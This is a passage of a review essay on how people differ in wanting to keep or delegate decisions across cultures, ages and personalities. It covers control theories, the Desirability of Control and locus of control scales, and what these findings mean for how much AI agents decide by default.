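# Who wants to keep decisions: differences between cultures, classes, ages and individuals, and what they mean for AI defaults

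## What it means to keep a decision or hand it over

Decision authority is the right to choose a course of action, as distinct from advising on it or carrying it out. Delegation means giving that right to another person or to a system. Delegation is common, as when patients leave the choice of treatment to a surgeon, savers pay a fund manager to invest for them, or grown children let their parents have the final say on a career. People differ in how readily they delegate and to whom, and psychologists, economists and medical researchers have studied these differences for several decades.

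AI agents are programs that plan and carry out tasks of several steps on a user's behalf. Someone has to set how much an agent may decide without asking, and one product may reach people of every age, class and country. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) argue in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* that this is a design decision separate from the agent's capability. A developer can require a very capable agent to consult its user before every action, or let a weak one run unattended on a simple task. If they are right, better technology alone will not determine how much agents should decide, so it is worth knowing what users want.

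### Being informed, advising, approving, deciding

*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) opens with an imagined user whose agent has found her a cheaper flight to her sister's wedding. She approves the new booking with a tap, but approval is only one part of the decision she might have kept for herself.

If she keeps only the right to be informed, the agent changes the booking and then sends her the new departure time. If she advises, she tells the agent beforehand that she hates early starts and has to land by noon, and it takes this into account when it picks a flight. If she approves, the agent picks a flight but doesn't change the booking until she agrees. If she decides, the agent gives her a list of flights and she chooses one or stays with the old one. Even then, the agent may fill in the forms and make the payment, because she can hand over that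 work and still keep the decision authority.

The same distinctions apply to money. Schaap and Bosse (2025), in *Beyond algorithm aversion*, asked British adults to imagine investing a tenth of their monthly income through an algorithm or a human expert. In one version, participants had "final say" and could refuse the transfer. In the other, the money left their bank account automatically and they could not influence the decision. The algorithm or expert does the analysis in both versions, so the difference is whether the participant has authority over the decision.

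Many people seem to want some split of this kind. Wheeler and colleagues surveyed 289 American adults who had used AI before, and concluded that delegation combines execution, collaboration, leadership and authority, which people can hand over separately. One respondent wanted an agent to find and coordinate appointment times but to "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment". It's not quite clear from the survey how common this is. Of 2,156 usable written answers, 48.0 percent asked the system to carry out the task or produce the result, and only 8.8 percent explicitly kept review, approval or the final say. But respondents were asked how the AI should do the task, so those who didn't mention approval may still have wanted to keep it.

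An approver has a real share of the authority because she can veto what the agent proposes, but the agent chooses the proposal. If it is booking a flight, she may never see the other options. Feng and colleagues distinguish five roles for the user: an operator decides, a collaborator shares the planning and the work with the agent, a consultant advises, an approver approves, and an observer is informed and has an emergency off-switch. They treat the approver as less involved than the consultant because the agent goes back to a consultant throughout the task but contacts an approver only when it gets stuck or is about to do something consequential. A user can therefore have the final say on a payment without having influenced the twenty choices that led to it. Feng and colleagues also list rubber-stamping as an open problem, since users who have stopped paying attention approve without care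 and their role becomes close to an observer's. Feng and colleagues don't measure how often this happens.

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces graded scales of this sort back to a ten-level scale that the engineers Sheridan and Verplank drew up for remote-controlled undersea work. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) notes that one can define the levels by the agent's performance, the agent's role or the user's role. The user's role is the natural choice for studying what people want to keep.

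### Wanting control, believing one has it, using it well

Saying that someone "likes to be in control" of their savings can mean several things. Desire for control is how much a person wants to influence events and make their own decisions. Perceived control is how much influence they believe they have over their life. Locus of control is a closely related concept, the general belief that outcomes depend on one's own actions (internal) or on chance and powerful people (external). Competence is separate from these, and is how good the person's decisions turn out to be.

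A person can be high on one of these and low on another. A retired teacher might insist on approving every transfer while believing that nothing she does will affect her returns and knowing little about funds. Her desire for control is high and the other two are low. An accountant might invest better than the agent, know it, and still prefer to have his evenings free. A keen amateur trader may want control, feel that he has it, and lose money year after year. If all three end up with the same setting on the same agent, an observer can infer very little about any of them from it. A person who delegates may also still be exercising what psychologists call proxy control, which means getting a result through someone better placed to act. It differs from primary control (changing the world to fit one's wishes) and secondary control (changing one's wishes to fit the world).

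*The intrinsic value of choice* (Bobadilla-Suarez, Sunstein and Sharot, 2017) reports an experiment that measured people's willingness to delegate separately from their ability and their belief in that ability. Participants chose between two coloured shapes for money. Unknown to them, the outcomes were random, so everyone was equally competent, with a true accuracy of 50 percent. Participants also estimated their own accuracy, a narrower belief than perceived control over life but of the same kind. On each trial of the main task, they could hand the choice to a computer algorithm whose success rate and fee they could see. They kept the choice on 47 to 48 percent of trials where the algorithm would have earned them more, but delegated on only about 5 percent of trials where choosing for themselves paid better. This difference remained after the researchers accounted for each person's estimate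 of their own accuracy, so overconfidence did not explain it. Without the separate measures, it would have been easy to attribute the whole pattern to overconfidence. Still, the participants were fifty volunteers with an average age of about 25, and their choices between meaningless shapes are weak evidence of how anyone would make decisions about their savings.

### Deciding for the result and deciding for its own sake

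A decision has instrumental value when keeping it leads to a better result. It has intrinsic value when a person would rather make it themselves even if the result were no better. Roughly,

value of keeping a decision = (expected result if I choose − expected result if the other chooses) + what choosing is worth to me in itself.

Suppose a saver is forecast to end the year with £1,020 if she manages her money and £1,050 if the agent does, and she decides to manage it herself. Choosing then seems to be worth at least £30 to her. But perhaps she doubts the £1,050 forecast, or suspects that the agent favours its maker's own products. In that case she is trying to get the better result, and may place no value on choosing for its own sake. Her decision alone doesn't show which reason she has. The difference becomes clearer as agents improve and build a track record, because this gives her more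 reason to hand over the decision if she cares about the result, but not if she values deciding for its own sake.

*Intrinsic Preferences for Choice Autonomy* (Freundt, Herz and Kopp, 2023) measures how much people value choosing apart from its results. Each of the 1,422 online participants first made ten choices between lotteries, which identified a pair that the person liked equally well, so there was nothing to gain from picking one over the other. The participant then made ten decisions between choosing from the pair at a given price and letting a stranger choose. Some prices were negative, so choosing earned a bonus. Someone who cares only about results should value choosing at zero. Of the participants, 53.8 percent would pay to choose, 19.1 percent valued choosing at zero, and 27.1 percent would give up money to have the stranger choose. The shares were similar among the half of the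 sample with the most consistent answers (55, 23 and 22 percent). The average amount was modest, about 5 percent of what the lotteries were worth to participants, but the variation is more interesting because more than a quarter of them were averse to choosing even when nothing was at stake in the choice.

Other experimenters report that people pay to keep decision rights and resist interference. In *The Control Premium* (Owens, Grossman and Fackler, 2014), quiz-takers gave up 8 to 15 percent of their expected earnings to keep control. In *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (Bartling, Fehr and Herz, 2013), subjects were indifferent between keeping a decision and delegating it only when delegating brought a gamble they valued 16.7 percent more. *Don't patronize me! An experiment on preferences for authorship* cites evidence that people would rather others did not affect their payoff at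 all.

It is less clear what exactly they are paying for. When Freundt and colleagues replaced the stranger with a coin toss, the average price fell from 67 points to 33, which suggests that people were paying partly to keep another person from deciding. *On the roots of the intrinsic value of decision rights* (2020) reports experiments in France and Japan in which participants in both countries valued holding control for itself. But of the three motives it tested (independence from others, power and self-reliance), only self-reliance had a significant effect. The two results may be compatible, because people know the odds of a coin toss but not how a stranger will choose, so some of the extra price may reflect a dislike of the unknown. In this respect, an AI agent could resemble either the coin or the stranger.

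Freundt and colleagues also compared their measure with locus of control and with a standard survey question on how much freedom and control people feel they have. They found no relation to either, which is a good reason to distinguish wanting control from believing one has it.

### What a default does

A default is the setting that applies unless the user changes it. Feng and colleagues sketch an approver version of an agent, in which the user can specify before the task starts which actions need approval, such as any login. If the user doesn't specify any, the developer's settings apply.

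When most people never change the default, it matters more than the other options. If one user in ten opens the settings of an agent with ten million users (both figures are invented), the developer has in effect fixed the level of decision authority for the other nine million. Some of them will be content with the default, but others never noticed the setting, did not understand it, or thought changing it was too much trouble. Choosing how many decisions to keep is itself a decision, so the people who would most like to avoid decisions may well be the ones who leave this one alone. How well a single default can fit depends on how widely users differ and on whether anyone can tell in advance what each user wants.

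### Differences between groups and within them

A statement such as "people in country B want more control than people in country A" compares averages. How much we can infer from it about an individual depends on the variance (the average squared distance of people's scores from the mean) and on how much of that variance is between countries rather than within them.

In a made-up example, four people in country A score 2, 4, 6 and 8 on a ten-point measure of desire for control, and four in country B score 4, 6, 8 and 10. The country means are 5 and 7, and the overall mean is 6. Each country's mean lies one point from the overall mean, so the variance between countries is 1. The variance within countries, which is people's average squared distance from their own country's mean, is 5. The total variance is therefore 6, and differences between countries account for one sixth of it, or about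 17 percent.

Although the average score in B is two points higher on a ten-point scale, a person from B scores higher than a person from A in only 10 of the 16 possible pairs. Three pairs are ties, and in the other three the person from A scores higher. If you guess each person's score from the overall mean, you will typically miss by about 2.4 points. Knowing their country reduces that to about 2.2.

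The experiment by Freundt and colleagues is a real example of this. Men would pay about 34 points more to choose than other participants of similar age, income and education, a sizeable gap given the overall average of 67. But gender, age, income, education, marriage, number of children and native language together explained only about 1 percent of the variance in what people would pay. Adding nationality, appetite for risk and some checks on data quality raised that to about 4 percent. Some of the remaining variance is surely noise, since a ten-question procedure can't measure a preference exactly. Because that noise counts as variance within groups, these percentages understate how much groups differ in the underlying preference, though there would have to be a great deal of noise for the true share to be more than half.

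### Kinds of evidence

Researchers have studied these differences in several ways, which do not all measure the same thing. Theories of control suggest why a culture or a person might care less about deciding, and so predict where differences should appear. Personality questionnaires measure desire for control and locus of control directly, but a score is relevant to AI only if it predicts what people delegate. Multi-country surveys can show how averages differ and how much variance lies between countries, but only if the questionnaire relates to the trait in the same way everywhere (measurement invariance). Experiments in which a parent, a friend or an expert makes the choice can establish cause and effect, such as whether picking a task makes people try harder at it. Studies of social class test whether having a choice means the same thing to people with different amounts of money and education.

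Patient surveys measure how involved people want to be in decisions with serious consequences (their preferred involvement), and can compare the old with the young. Studies of recommendation systems show what people do with suggestions they are free to ignore. Opinion surveys on AI record what people would permit in general, while scenario studies cover specific tasks and can compare how much the task and the person each affect the answer. Usage records show what people hand over, but they leave out everyone who didn't use the system, and they don't show whether a user wanted the arrangement or never changed the settings.

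Answers about imagined cases also need some caution. When Schaap and Bosse asked people to imagine an investment, offering them the final say had a small effect on whether they preferred the algorithm or the human expert. In a repeat with £1 of real money, the offer had no significant effect. Expected profit was the main influence both times. A pound is a very small stake, so this is weak evidence about how people would treat their own savings.

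## Theories of why people and cultures differ in wanting control

People who let someone else decide may still want control, but in the 1960s and 1970s many psychologists took passive and submissive behaviour in general as a sign that people didn't much want it. Research on learned helplessness suggested that people stop trying to influence what happens when they keep finding that their actions make no difference. Research on locus of control linked compliance and withdrawal to the belief that outcomes depend on chance or powerful people. Later theorists proposed other reasons for leaving a decision to someone else, and they disagree about who will do it and when.

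### Changing the world or fitting in with it

Rothbaum, Weisz and Snyder (1982), in *Changing the World and Changing the Self*, argued that people value control too much to give it up easily, so when one way of getting it fails, they usually try another. In their account, people first try to change the world (primary control) and, if that fails, may try to change themselves (secondary control). But Rothbaum and colleagues call the evidence for this order far from clear-cut, and they expect people to alternate between the two or combine them, as when negotiating a compromise.

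They describe four forms of secondary control. Suppose a woman has applied for a visa and can do nothing more to influence the result. She might expect a refusal so that it can't disappoint her (predictive control). She might think of herself as a lucky person and feel that chance is on her side (illusory control). She might identify with her well-known lawyer and feel stronger because of his successes (vicarious control). Or she might make the delay easier to accept by seeing it as a useful pause in her life (interpretive control).

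Each form of secondary control has a primary counterpart, and vicarious control is the important one for delegation. In its primary form, a person manipulates or imitates someone powerful to get a result, while in its secondary form the association is rewarding in itself. Two clients of the same fund manager might therefore behave identically for years, one because she wants the returns and the other because he is proud to be with a famous firm. Their behavior would probably differ only after bad results, when she has a reason to leave and he may not.

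Much of Rothbaum and colleagues' evidence is about expectations. In a 1971 experiment by Mettee, people failed a test, succeeded at another, and then had a chance to change their correct answers. Those who expected an interview that would very likely confirm their earlier failure changed more of these answers than those who expected no interview. But those who thought the later failure was certain kept their correct answers. Rothbaum and colleagues explain this as an effort to avoid disappointment, since success raises hopes only if failure is still in doubt. They also cite a finding closer to delegation, that people feel more stress when they have a choice that matters but lack the information to make it well. This would explain why a patient who can't compare two treatments might be glad to leave the choice to her doctor.

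### Japan and America

Two of the three theorists then applied the idea to cultures. In *Standing Out and Standing In*, Weisz, Rothbaum and Blackburn (1984) suggested that everyone mixes primary and secondary control, with more secondary control in the mix in Japan than in America. In all five studies they found comparing locus of control in the two countries, the Japanese participants were more external. In 1950s surveys of values, Japanese respondents gave their highest rating to a way of life based on close alignment with others, which Americans rated lower than any other national group did. In a 1964 survey, 54 percent of Japanese workers and 4 percent of American workers said they would normally give up their seat on a crowded bus to their supervisor.

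Weisz and colleagues' example of *ringi*, a Japanese procedure for business decisions, bears most directly on decision authority. Middle managers write a proposal, their peers consider it, then people above and below them do, and the participants put their seals on the document. The procedure deliberately leaves unclear who is responsible for the result. Weisz and colleagues argue that each participant gives up personal control over the decision but gains certainty about how the group will reach it and that everyone will accept it. This is some evidence that people can be comfortable without the final say, but weaker evidence that they would hand a decision to a single agent, because nobody does that in *ringi*.

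Weisz and colleagues called their article "frankly exploratory and speculative". They acknowledged that it relied mostly on anecdotes, ethnography and history, mixed examples from the past and the present, and took little account of differences within each country, such as social class. The locus of control studies also measured what people believed about the causes of events, not how much control they wanted. Later writers often extended the argument from Japan to collectivist cultures in general, a much broader claim that other researchers have since tested in 27 nations.

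The theory is also hard to refute by observing behaviour. Japanese pupils work hard and compete for places at the best schools, which looks like primary control. Weisz and colleagues acknowledge this, but suggest that the pupils may be aligning themselves with their families by meeting their families' hopes. Weisz, Rothbaum and Blackburn, replying to comments from the Japanese psychologists Azuma and Kojima, agreed that there may be several ways to exercise each kind of control and added that both kinds can underlie the same act. That seems right, but it means researchers have to find out why people defer as well as how often.

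### Whether primary control always comes first

In *A Life-Span Theory of Control* (1995), Jutta Heckhausen and Richard Schulz argued that people prefer primary control to secondary control whatever their culture. They also argued that primary control has greater adaptive value, because people have to act on their surroundings to meet their needs and develop their abilities. Secondary control supports primary control by protecting motivation after a failure and by helping people drop a hopeless goal and commit to a better one.

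Their account of ageing distinguishes striving for primary control from the capacity for it. The capacity grows through childhood, is greatest in midlife, and declines in old age as people lose health and social roles. The striving stays strong throughout life. Older people therefore rely more on secondary control and get help to compensate for lost abilities. A man of eighty might hand his tax return to his daughter so that he has the energy to keep running his own household. If a survey recorded only who does the tax return, he would seem to want less control than at fifty, though on this theory he wants just as much.

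Gould (1999) objected that the theory was too Western and underestimated secondary control in collectivist societies. Heckhausen and Schulz replied in *The Primacy of Primary Control Is a Human Universal*. Part of the disagreement is about what it means for primary control to come first. If it comes first because survival depends on it, a survey in which Japanese respondents value harmony more than Americans do doesn't count against the theory. If the claim is that everyone prefers primary control, such a survey is relevant, and so is the experiment by Freundt and colleagues in which some participants gave up money to have a stranger choose for them. A defender of the theory could reply that the choice in that experiment gave participants almost nothing to control.

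### Independent and interdependent selves

*Culture and the Self* (Markus and Kitayama, 1991) traces cultural differences to how people think of a person. It describes an independent model of the self, in which a person is separate and self-directed, and an interdependent model, in which a person is bound to others and responsive to them. Each model comes with ideas about how people should live, such as expressing their own preferences in the first and keeping relationships harmonious in the second.

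According to *Who needs control* (Gibbs, Kim and colleagues, 2023), people with an independent self tend to have a disjoint model of agency, in which they act on their own intentions and try to influence the world. People with an interdependent self tend to have a conjoint model, in which they act with reference to other people and adjust to them. A daughter whose own goals include satisfying her parents' wishes loses less when they choose for her. The theory therefore implies that people with an interdependent self will mind less when someone else decides, but mainly when that person is close to them. They have no special reason to defer to a stranger, or to software from a company they have never heard of.

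Gibbs and colleagues cite marketing research in which European American and Asian American shoppers were equally likely to play a promotional game for a discount, but the European Americans were much less willing to use a discount they had won. This was partly because they saw it as an attempt to get them to buy something, and so as a threat to their free choice. The finding is evidence that the groups differ in how they react to influence. Shoppers in both groups still made their own decisions, so it isn't evidence that either group would rather have someone else decide.

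Morling, Kitayama and Miyamoto (2002) asked people in the United States and Japan about times when they had influenced their surroundings and times when they had adjusted to them. Americans remembered more acts of influence, and more recent ones, while Japanese participants showed the same pattern for acts of adjustment. When new participants imagined themselves in these situations, the American acts of influence made them feel especially capable, and the Japanese acts of adjustment made them feel especially close to others. In an earlier study of aerobics classes, Morling found that Americans were more likely than Japanese participants to change a move that was too hard for them.

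These results may reflect what people want, but they may also reflect the situations each society provides. Morling herself later proposed that researchers pay less attention to what is "inside the head" and more to people's surroundings (described in Reich and Infurna, *Perceived Control*, 2017). If she is right, an American who moves to Osaka might start adjusting more without any change in personality. It is also risky to infer what people want from how often they defer, because some may have few opportunities to do anything else.

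### Whether secondary control is control at all

Rothbaum and colleagues wrote that it was "not crucial" whether one used the word control for fitting in with the world, but other psychologists thought it was important. In *Secondary Control Reviewed and Defined*, Morling and Evered (2006) found that researchers used the term "secondary control" in two ways. Some meant getting back a feeling of control indirectly. Others meant fitting in, that is, accepting circumstances and adjusting oneself to them. Morling and Evered recommended the second meaning, which doesn't require the person to be seeking control.

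Ellen Skinner replied in 2007 with a paper subtitled *Is It Secondary? Is It Control?* She agreed that people adjust themselves to circumstances and that this matters, but argued that it is neither secondary nor a kind of control. Morling and Evered more or less conceded the point about the name by titling their response *The Construct Formerly Known as Secondary Control*.

The dispute is partly about wording, but the two meanings lead to different expectations about people who defer. If a man lets his brother manage the family's money because it makes him feel more secure, he will probably want to know what his brother is going to do, and surprises will upset him. If he does it to fit in with the family, he may not care about the details, but he would be unhappy if a better-qualified outsider took over. I expect an AI agent could satisfy the first man more easily, because it can be predictable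 without belonging to the family.

### Proxy control

Albert Bandura, the psychologist who developed the idea of self-efficacy, argued that people can act for themselves, act together, or get someone else to act for them, which he called proxy control. They use a proxy when they lack the skill, think the other person will do better, or don't want the burden. Bandura warned that people who rely on proxies may not develop their own abilities and may come to depend on the proxy's competence and goodwill.

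Someone who uses a proxy still wants the same result and hasn't changed her wishes to fit the world, so proxy control is closer to primary control than to secondary control. If people cared only about the result, they would delegate whenever they expected the agent to do better by enough to cover its fee. But participants in a study by Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues often kept a choice even when delegating would have paid better. Proxy control can explain why people delegate, but some other motive is needed to explain why they so often refuse.

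Susumu Yamaguchi used the idea to reinterpret cultural differences, arguing in 2001 that where harmony is important, people avoid disrupting it by openly imposing their will and instead pursue their goals through intermediaries or groups. A son who wants to change careers might ask his aunt to raise it with his father. He looks deferential, but his wishes are as firm as those of a son who argues with his father directly. According to the theory of Weisz and colleagues, he would be more likely to adjust his wishes. Researchers could distinguish between the two explanations by asking people what they want before and after they defer.

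Yamaguchi, Gelfand and colleagues (2005), in *The Cultural Psychology of Control*, found that Japanese participants were more optimistic about a good outcome in a group than alone, while American men were more optimistic alone. This suggests that a Japanese person who gives up individual control may still expect to get results. But the finding concerns control by a group the person belongs to, and trusting a proxy to act alone could be quite different.

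### Compensatory control

Aaron Kay and his colleagues developed compensatory control theory, which is based on the idea that people need to see the world as orderly. Gibbs and colleagues describe three steps. First, losing personal control makes the world seem less predictable. People then look for order elsewhere, for example in God, the government or a clear hierarchy. Finally, once the world seems orderly again, they recover a sense of personal control and return to pursuing their goals. The source of order doesn't have to be friendly, which is how the theory's supporters explain why some people prefer a conspiracy theory to the thought that events are random.

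*The Mutual Constitution of Culture and Psyche* (Ma, Savani and colleagues, 2023) applied the theory to tight cultures, which have strict social norms and punish people who break them. Its seven studies in the United States, China and Singapore tested whether people who lack control prefer tight cultures and whether tight cultures in turn reduce personal control.

The first two studies were surveys. Among several thousand American adults, those who felt less control over their lives said they would most like to live in slightly tighter states. The relationship was tiny. A one-point difference on the seven-point control scale went with 0.29 points of tightness, on a measure with a standard deviation of about 12. The survey didn't record where people already lived, so some may have named their home state. The relationship was stronger among 225 employees of a Chinese clothing retailer. Those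 who felt less control the first time they were surveyed wanted stricter norms at work the second time (a correlation of −0.25), partly because they had a greater need for structure.

The third study was an experiment with 126 participants at a university in Singapore. Half got random feedback on a puzzle, which was meant to reduce their sense of control, and half got no feedback. All of them then judged how another player had shared some points, and could pay to reward sharing or punish selfishness. The random-feedback group paid to do this in 8.8 of 20 rounds on average, compared with 6.7 in the other group. Ma and colleagues report this as a clear effect, but their statistical model assumes much less variation between participants than there was. In a simple comparison of the averages, the gap of 2.1 is less than twice its standard error of about 1.2. The stakes were also very low, since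 each reward or punishment cost half a Singapore cent.

The other four studies were online experiments with Americans. People who wrote about a time when they lacked control had a greater need for structure than people who wrote about having it (5.4 against 4.6 on a seven-point scale). Full-time workers who had listed reasons for working in a structured way rated behaviours such as arguing or swearing at work as slightly more inappropriate than those who had listed reasons for spontaneity (4.4 against 4.1). In the last two studies, people imagined a job at a company with a tight or a loose culture. They expected less personal control at the tight company (4.4 against 5.8) but more collective control, meaning that employees could achieve things together (5.8 against 5.0).

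Together, the experiments reasonably support the idea that losing control makes people want structure. They provide much weaker evidence that it makes people delegate, because wanting clear rules is different from wanting someone else to decide. A person who has just lost control might welcome an agent that follows a fixed procedure but avoid a more capable one that seems erratic. The studies also don't establish that cultures differ, since Ma and colleagues used different methods in each country and never compared countries on the same measure.

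Supporters of the theory differ on how culture affects people's response to losing control. Gibbs and colleagues think that people with an interdependent self are less likely to feel threatened by a loss of personal control, and so have less need to compensate for it. Ma and colleagues suggest that people in collectivist cultures may be more inclined to compensate through outside order, while people in individualist cultures try to rebuild their personal control directly. Kay is an author of both papers, so this is probably an open question within the theory.

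### Rival predictions

Most of these theorists were not writing about delegation, so several entries in the table, especially in the last column, are inferred from the mechanisms they describe.

| Theory | Culture | Age | Deference to a trusted agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary and secondary control | Japanese people adjust to circumstances more than Americans do | No specific prediction, but people adjust more where their own efforts keep failing | More likely when acting for oneself seems useless; being close to a powerful agent can be its own reward |
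| Lifespan theory | People put primary control first everywhere, though customs differ | The desire for control stays strong while the capacity declines, so older people get more help | A way to save effort for the goals that matter most |
| Independent and interdependent selves | People with an interdependent self mind less when someone close to them decides | No specific prediction | Depends on the relationship, so family has an advantage over a skilled stranger |
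| Proxy control | People use intermediaries more where open self-assertion would disturb harmony | Older people delegate more only where the agent's skill now exceeds their own, or the burden has grown | Depends on the agent's competence and loyalty, and increases as the agent improves |
| Compensatory control | Unsettled: interdependent people may feel less threatened by a loss of control, or may rely more on outside order | No specific prediction, except where ageing makes people feel less in control | More likely after a loss of control, provided that the agent seems orderly and predictable |

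## Questionnaires on desire for control and locus of control, and whether they predict delegation

The theories of control disagree about who will let someone else decide, but most assume that people differ in how much control they want or believe they have. Psychologists usually measure these differences with questionnaires. If the scores predicted what people delegate, a developer could ask new users a few questions and use the answers to set how much the agent may decide for each of them.

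### The Desirability of Control Scale

The psychologists Jerry Burger and Harris Cooper published their questionnaire on desire for control in 1979. It has 20 statements, such as "I enjoy making my own decisions" and "I would prefer to be a leader than a follower". People rate from 1 to 7 how well each statement describes them. Researchers reverse the ratings of statements that express a wish for less control, such as "Others usually know what is best for me", then add up all the ratings, so totals range from 20 to 140. *The Desirability of Control Scale* (McCutcheon, 2000) reports that Burger and Cooper's 453 psychology students scored 100.5 on average. That is about 5 out of 7 per statement, so a low scorer usually wants less control than most people but still wants some.

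Coefficient alpha, one check on such a scale, is close to 1 when people who agree with one statement tend to agree with the others. McCutcheon found an alpha of 0.78 among 94 adults recruited around Orlando, Florida, and 0.76 among another 109. Burger and Cooper had found about 0.80, and the Hebrew version's alpha is 0.79, according to the Academic College of Tel Aviv-Yaffo's *The Desirability of Control Scale (DC)* (2024). When people took the original scale twice, their two scores correlated at 0.75, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one.

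These figures are good enough for comparing groups but not for judging an individual. Scores in McCutcheon's first group had a standard deviation of 14.1 and an alpha of 0.78. Together, these imply a typical error of about 6.6 points in one person's score. Someone with the average score of 102 might have a true score anywhere from 89 to 115, and nearly two thirds of the group probably scored within that range.

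McCutcheon also compared the scores with other people's impressions. The graduate students who recruited the first group heard a description of people high and low in desire for control, and named anyone they were certain fitted it. The 30 people they named as high averaged 109.5 and the 15 named as low averaged 90.5, a large gap. In the second group, the recruiters named people who seemed most or least likely to seek leadership. Their averages were much closer (104.3 and 98.7) and the difference wasn't statistically significant, although a test on 45 people could easily have missed a moderate one.

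A bigger problem for predicting delegation is that the total score combines several different wishes. Burger and Cooper described high scorers as people who are decisive, seek to lead and try to prevent bad outcomes, and low scorers as people who "may prefer that many of their daily decisions be made by others". But someone can badly want to prevent a bad outcome and be glad for an expert to do it. A statement about avoiding other drivers' mistakes correlated at only −0.04 with the rest of the scale in McCutcheon's first group and 0.14 in the second. Item 16, about wishing to push daily decisions onto someone else, is perhaps the closest to delegation, and it correlated at only 0.06 with the rest in the second group. This may be chance, since the item wasn't among the weak ones in the first group, but it is a reason to doubt that the total score measures willingness to delegate in particular.

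### Rotter's scale and Levenson's three scores

Julian Rotter's 1966 locus of control scale has 29 pairs of statements, and people pick the one in each pair that they agree with more. Six pairs are fillers that disguise the purpose, and the score is the number of external statements picked in the other 23. In one pair, reproduced by UC San Diego, the internal statement is "What happens to me is my own doing", and the external one is that the person sometimes lacks enough control over where their life is going. Another pair is about whether the people are responsible for bad government in the long run. Someone who feels in control of their own life but powerless in politics would therefore get a mixed score.

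In the 1970s, Hanna Levenson replaced Rotter's single score with three, for internality, powerful others and chance. People rate separate statements for each, so they can score high on more than one. Rotter's score doesn't distinguish between powerful others and chance, and the difference matters for delegation. If a man thinks luck determines what his savings will earn, he has little reason to pay an agent to manage them. If he thinks banks and large investors determine it, he might want a skilled agent on his side, or he might refuse one because he suspects the agent works for them.

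### Four combinations of scores

Burger and Cooper reported that their scale measured something distinct from Rotter's. McCutcheon's results are consistent with this. Desire for control correlated at only −0.21 with a questionnaire on feeling powerless, which is close to an external locus of control, so the two measures shared about 4 percent of their variance. If the correlation with locus of control is about the same size, and researchers split people at the middle score on both measures, roughly 43 percent would either want control without believing they have it, or believe they have it without wanting much, compared with 50 percent if the traits were unrelated.

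Suppose an energy company offers its customers an agent that will move them to a cheaper contract whenever it finds one. A builder wants control and believes he has it. He would probably keep the final say, or let the agent act under his own rules. A nurse wants control but believes that companies decide what she pays. She might refuse the agent as one more thing outside her control, or accept it because it seems the only way to fight back. Her scores wouldn't show which she would do, although Levenson's scale might help, as might asking whether she thinks the agent works for her or for the company.

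A translator believes he could find a good contract himself but doesn't want to. He can delegate comfortably because he expects to be able to take the decision back if the agent does badly. A student neither wants control nor believes she has any, so she may well ignore the offer and stay with whatever arrangement the company has chosen. Both could have the same low score for desire for control, but he would be delegating deliberately, while she might never make a choice. These predictions are only inferences from what the scales measure, but they suggest that a score for either desire for control or locus of control will often be a poor guide to delegation on its own.

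### What a high desire for control predicts

Burger and Cooper also ran an experiment on the illusion of control, the belief that one can influence chance events. Only participants with a high desire for control showed this belief. McCutcheon notes that later research linked high scores to gambling and to discomfort in crowds. The illusion could lead people to delegate less even if they care only about results, because they would overestimate how well they would do themselves.

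People who want control also want things to turn out well, which can be a reason to delegate. In a 1989 review, Burger discussed situations in which people react badly to having more control. One is when having it makes a good result less likely, and people may then prefer to hand it to someone more likely to do well. For example, a traveller who plans every hour of her holiday still wants a pilot to fly the plane. But participants in Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues' experiment often refused to delegate even when delegating would have left them with more money.

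These findings suggest that the effect of desire for control depends on how good the other decision-maker seems. People with high scores might be less willing than others to delegate to a mediocre agent, but just as willing to delegate to an excellent one. A study that averaged over good and bad agents could then find almost no relation between the scores and delegation, even though the trait mattered in some cases. A better study would vary the agent's visible success rate and test whether high and low scorers respond to it differently.

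### Locus of control and attitudes to AI

Recent studies of control and AI have mostly measured locus of control, and they have surveyed attitudes more often than they have observed delegation. Rahman, AlShakhsi and colleagues (2025), in *On the role of personality in attitudes toward AI*, surveyed 316 people in the UK and 323 Arab participants, using scenarios that varied whether people could choose an alternative to the AI and whether many others already used and accepted it. They then tested how well locus of control, need for cognition (how much someone enjoys thinking) and five broad personality traits predicted acceptance of AI (seeing personal and social benefits in it) and fear of it (concern about risks and ethics).

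People with a more internal locus of control were more accepting of AI, perhaps because they see it as a tool that will do what they want. If so, they can accept AI and still keep decision authority. Rahman and colleagues also found that personality mattered less than they had expected, and that being free to refuse the AI had a limited effect. Yet Alshakhsi, Almourad and colleagues (2025), in *Designing AI to foster acceptance*, a paper from many of the same researchers, stressed the importance of offering a human alternative. Both findings can be true if most people like having the alternative a little, whatever their personality.

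A related survey better shows the size of these effects. In *Artificial Intelligence vs. Users' Well-Being and the Role of Personal Factors*, Liebherr, Babiker and colleagues (2025) asked 281 British and 281 Arab adults how AI contributed to their well-being. They measured locus of control with only four statements, two internal and two external. Their model also included five personality traits, age, gender and self-rated competence with AI. The full model explained 34 percent of the variance in the British answers and 49 percent in the Arab ones, or 31 and 47 percent after correcting for the number of predictors.

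Locus of control accounted for only a small part of this. With the other factors held constant, a difference of one standard deviation in internal locus went with 0.11 standard deviations of reported well-being in the British sample and 0.28 in the Arab sample. The figures for external locus were close to zero. Leaving internal locus out of the model would reduce the explained variance by only about 1 percentage point in the British sample and 6 in the Arab sample, as calculated from the published statistics. Self-rated competence predicted about as well as the personality traits. Liebherr and Ali had not expected this, they told Dolan (2026) in *How personality and culture relate to our perceptions of artificial intelligence*.

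Even the 6 percent is probably an overestimate of the relevance to delegation. The researchers took the well-being questions from a general questionnaire and changed only the introduction, which told people to think of AI. Cheerful people who feel in charge of their lives might give high ratings whatever the introduction mentioned. Consistent with this, people lower in neuroticism, the tendency to feel anxious, gave higher ratings in both samples. Someone can also feel that AI improves her life because it answers her questions, without ever letting it decide anything.

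The direction of the relationship also differs between studies. Liebherr and colleagues cite Novozhilova and colleagues (2024), who found that people with a weaker internal locus of control were more comfortable with AI in their daily routines. The results may be compatible, because someone who feels in control could think well of AI and still want to approve everything it does.

An earlier result gave researchers some hope for locus of control. Sharan and Romano (2020) studied trust in a card game whose players could follow suggestions labelled as coming from people or from an algorithm. Liebherr and colleagues report that locus of control predicted trust in AI better than the five broad personality traits did. The result was at least partly about behaviour, but following a suggestion isn't delegation, because the player still decides each time. A guess about a card also matters much less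 to most people than their job or savings.

### When managers let AI talk for them

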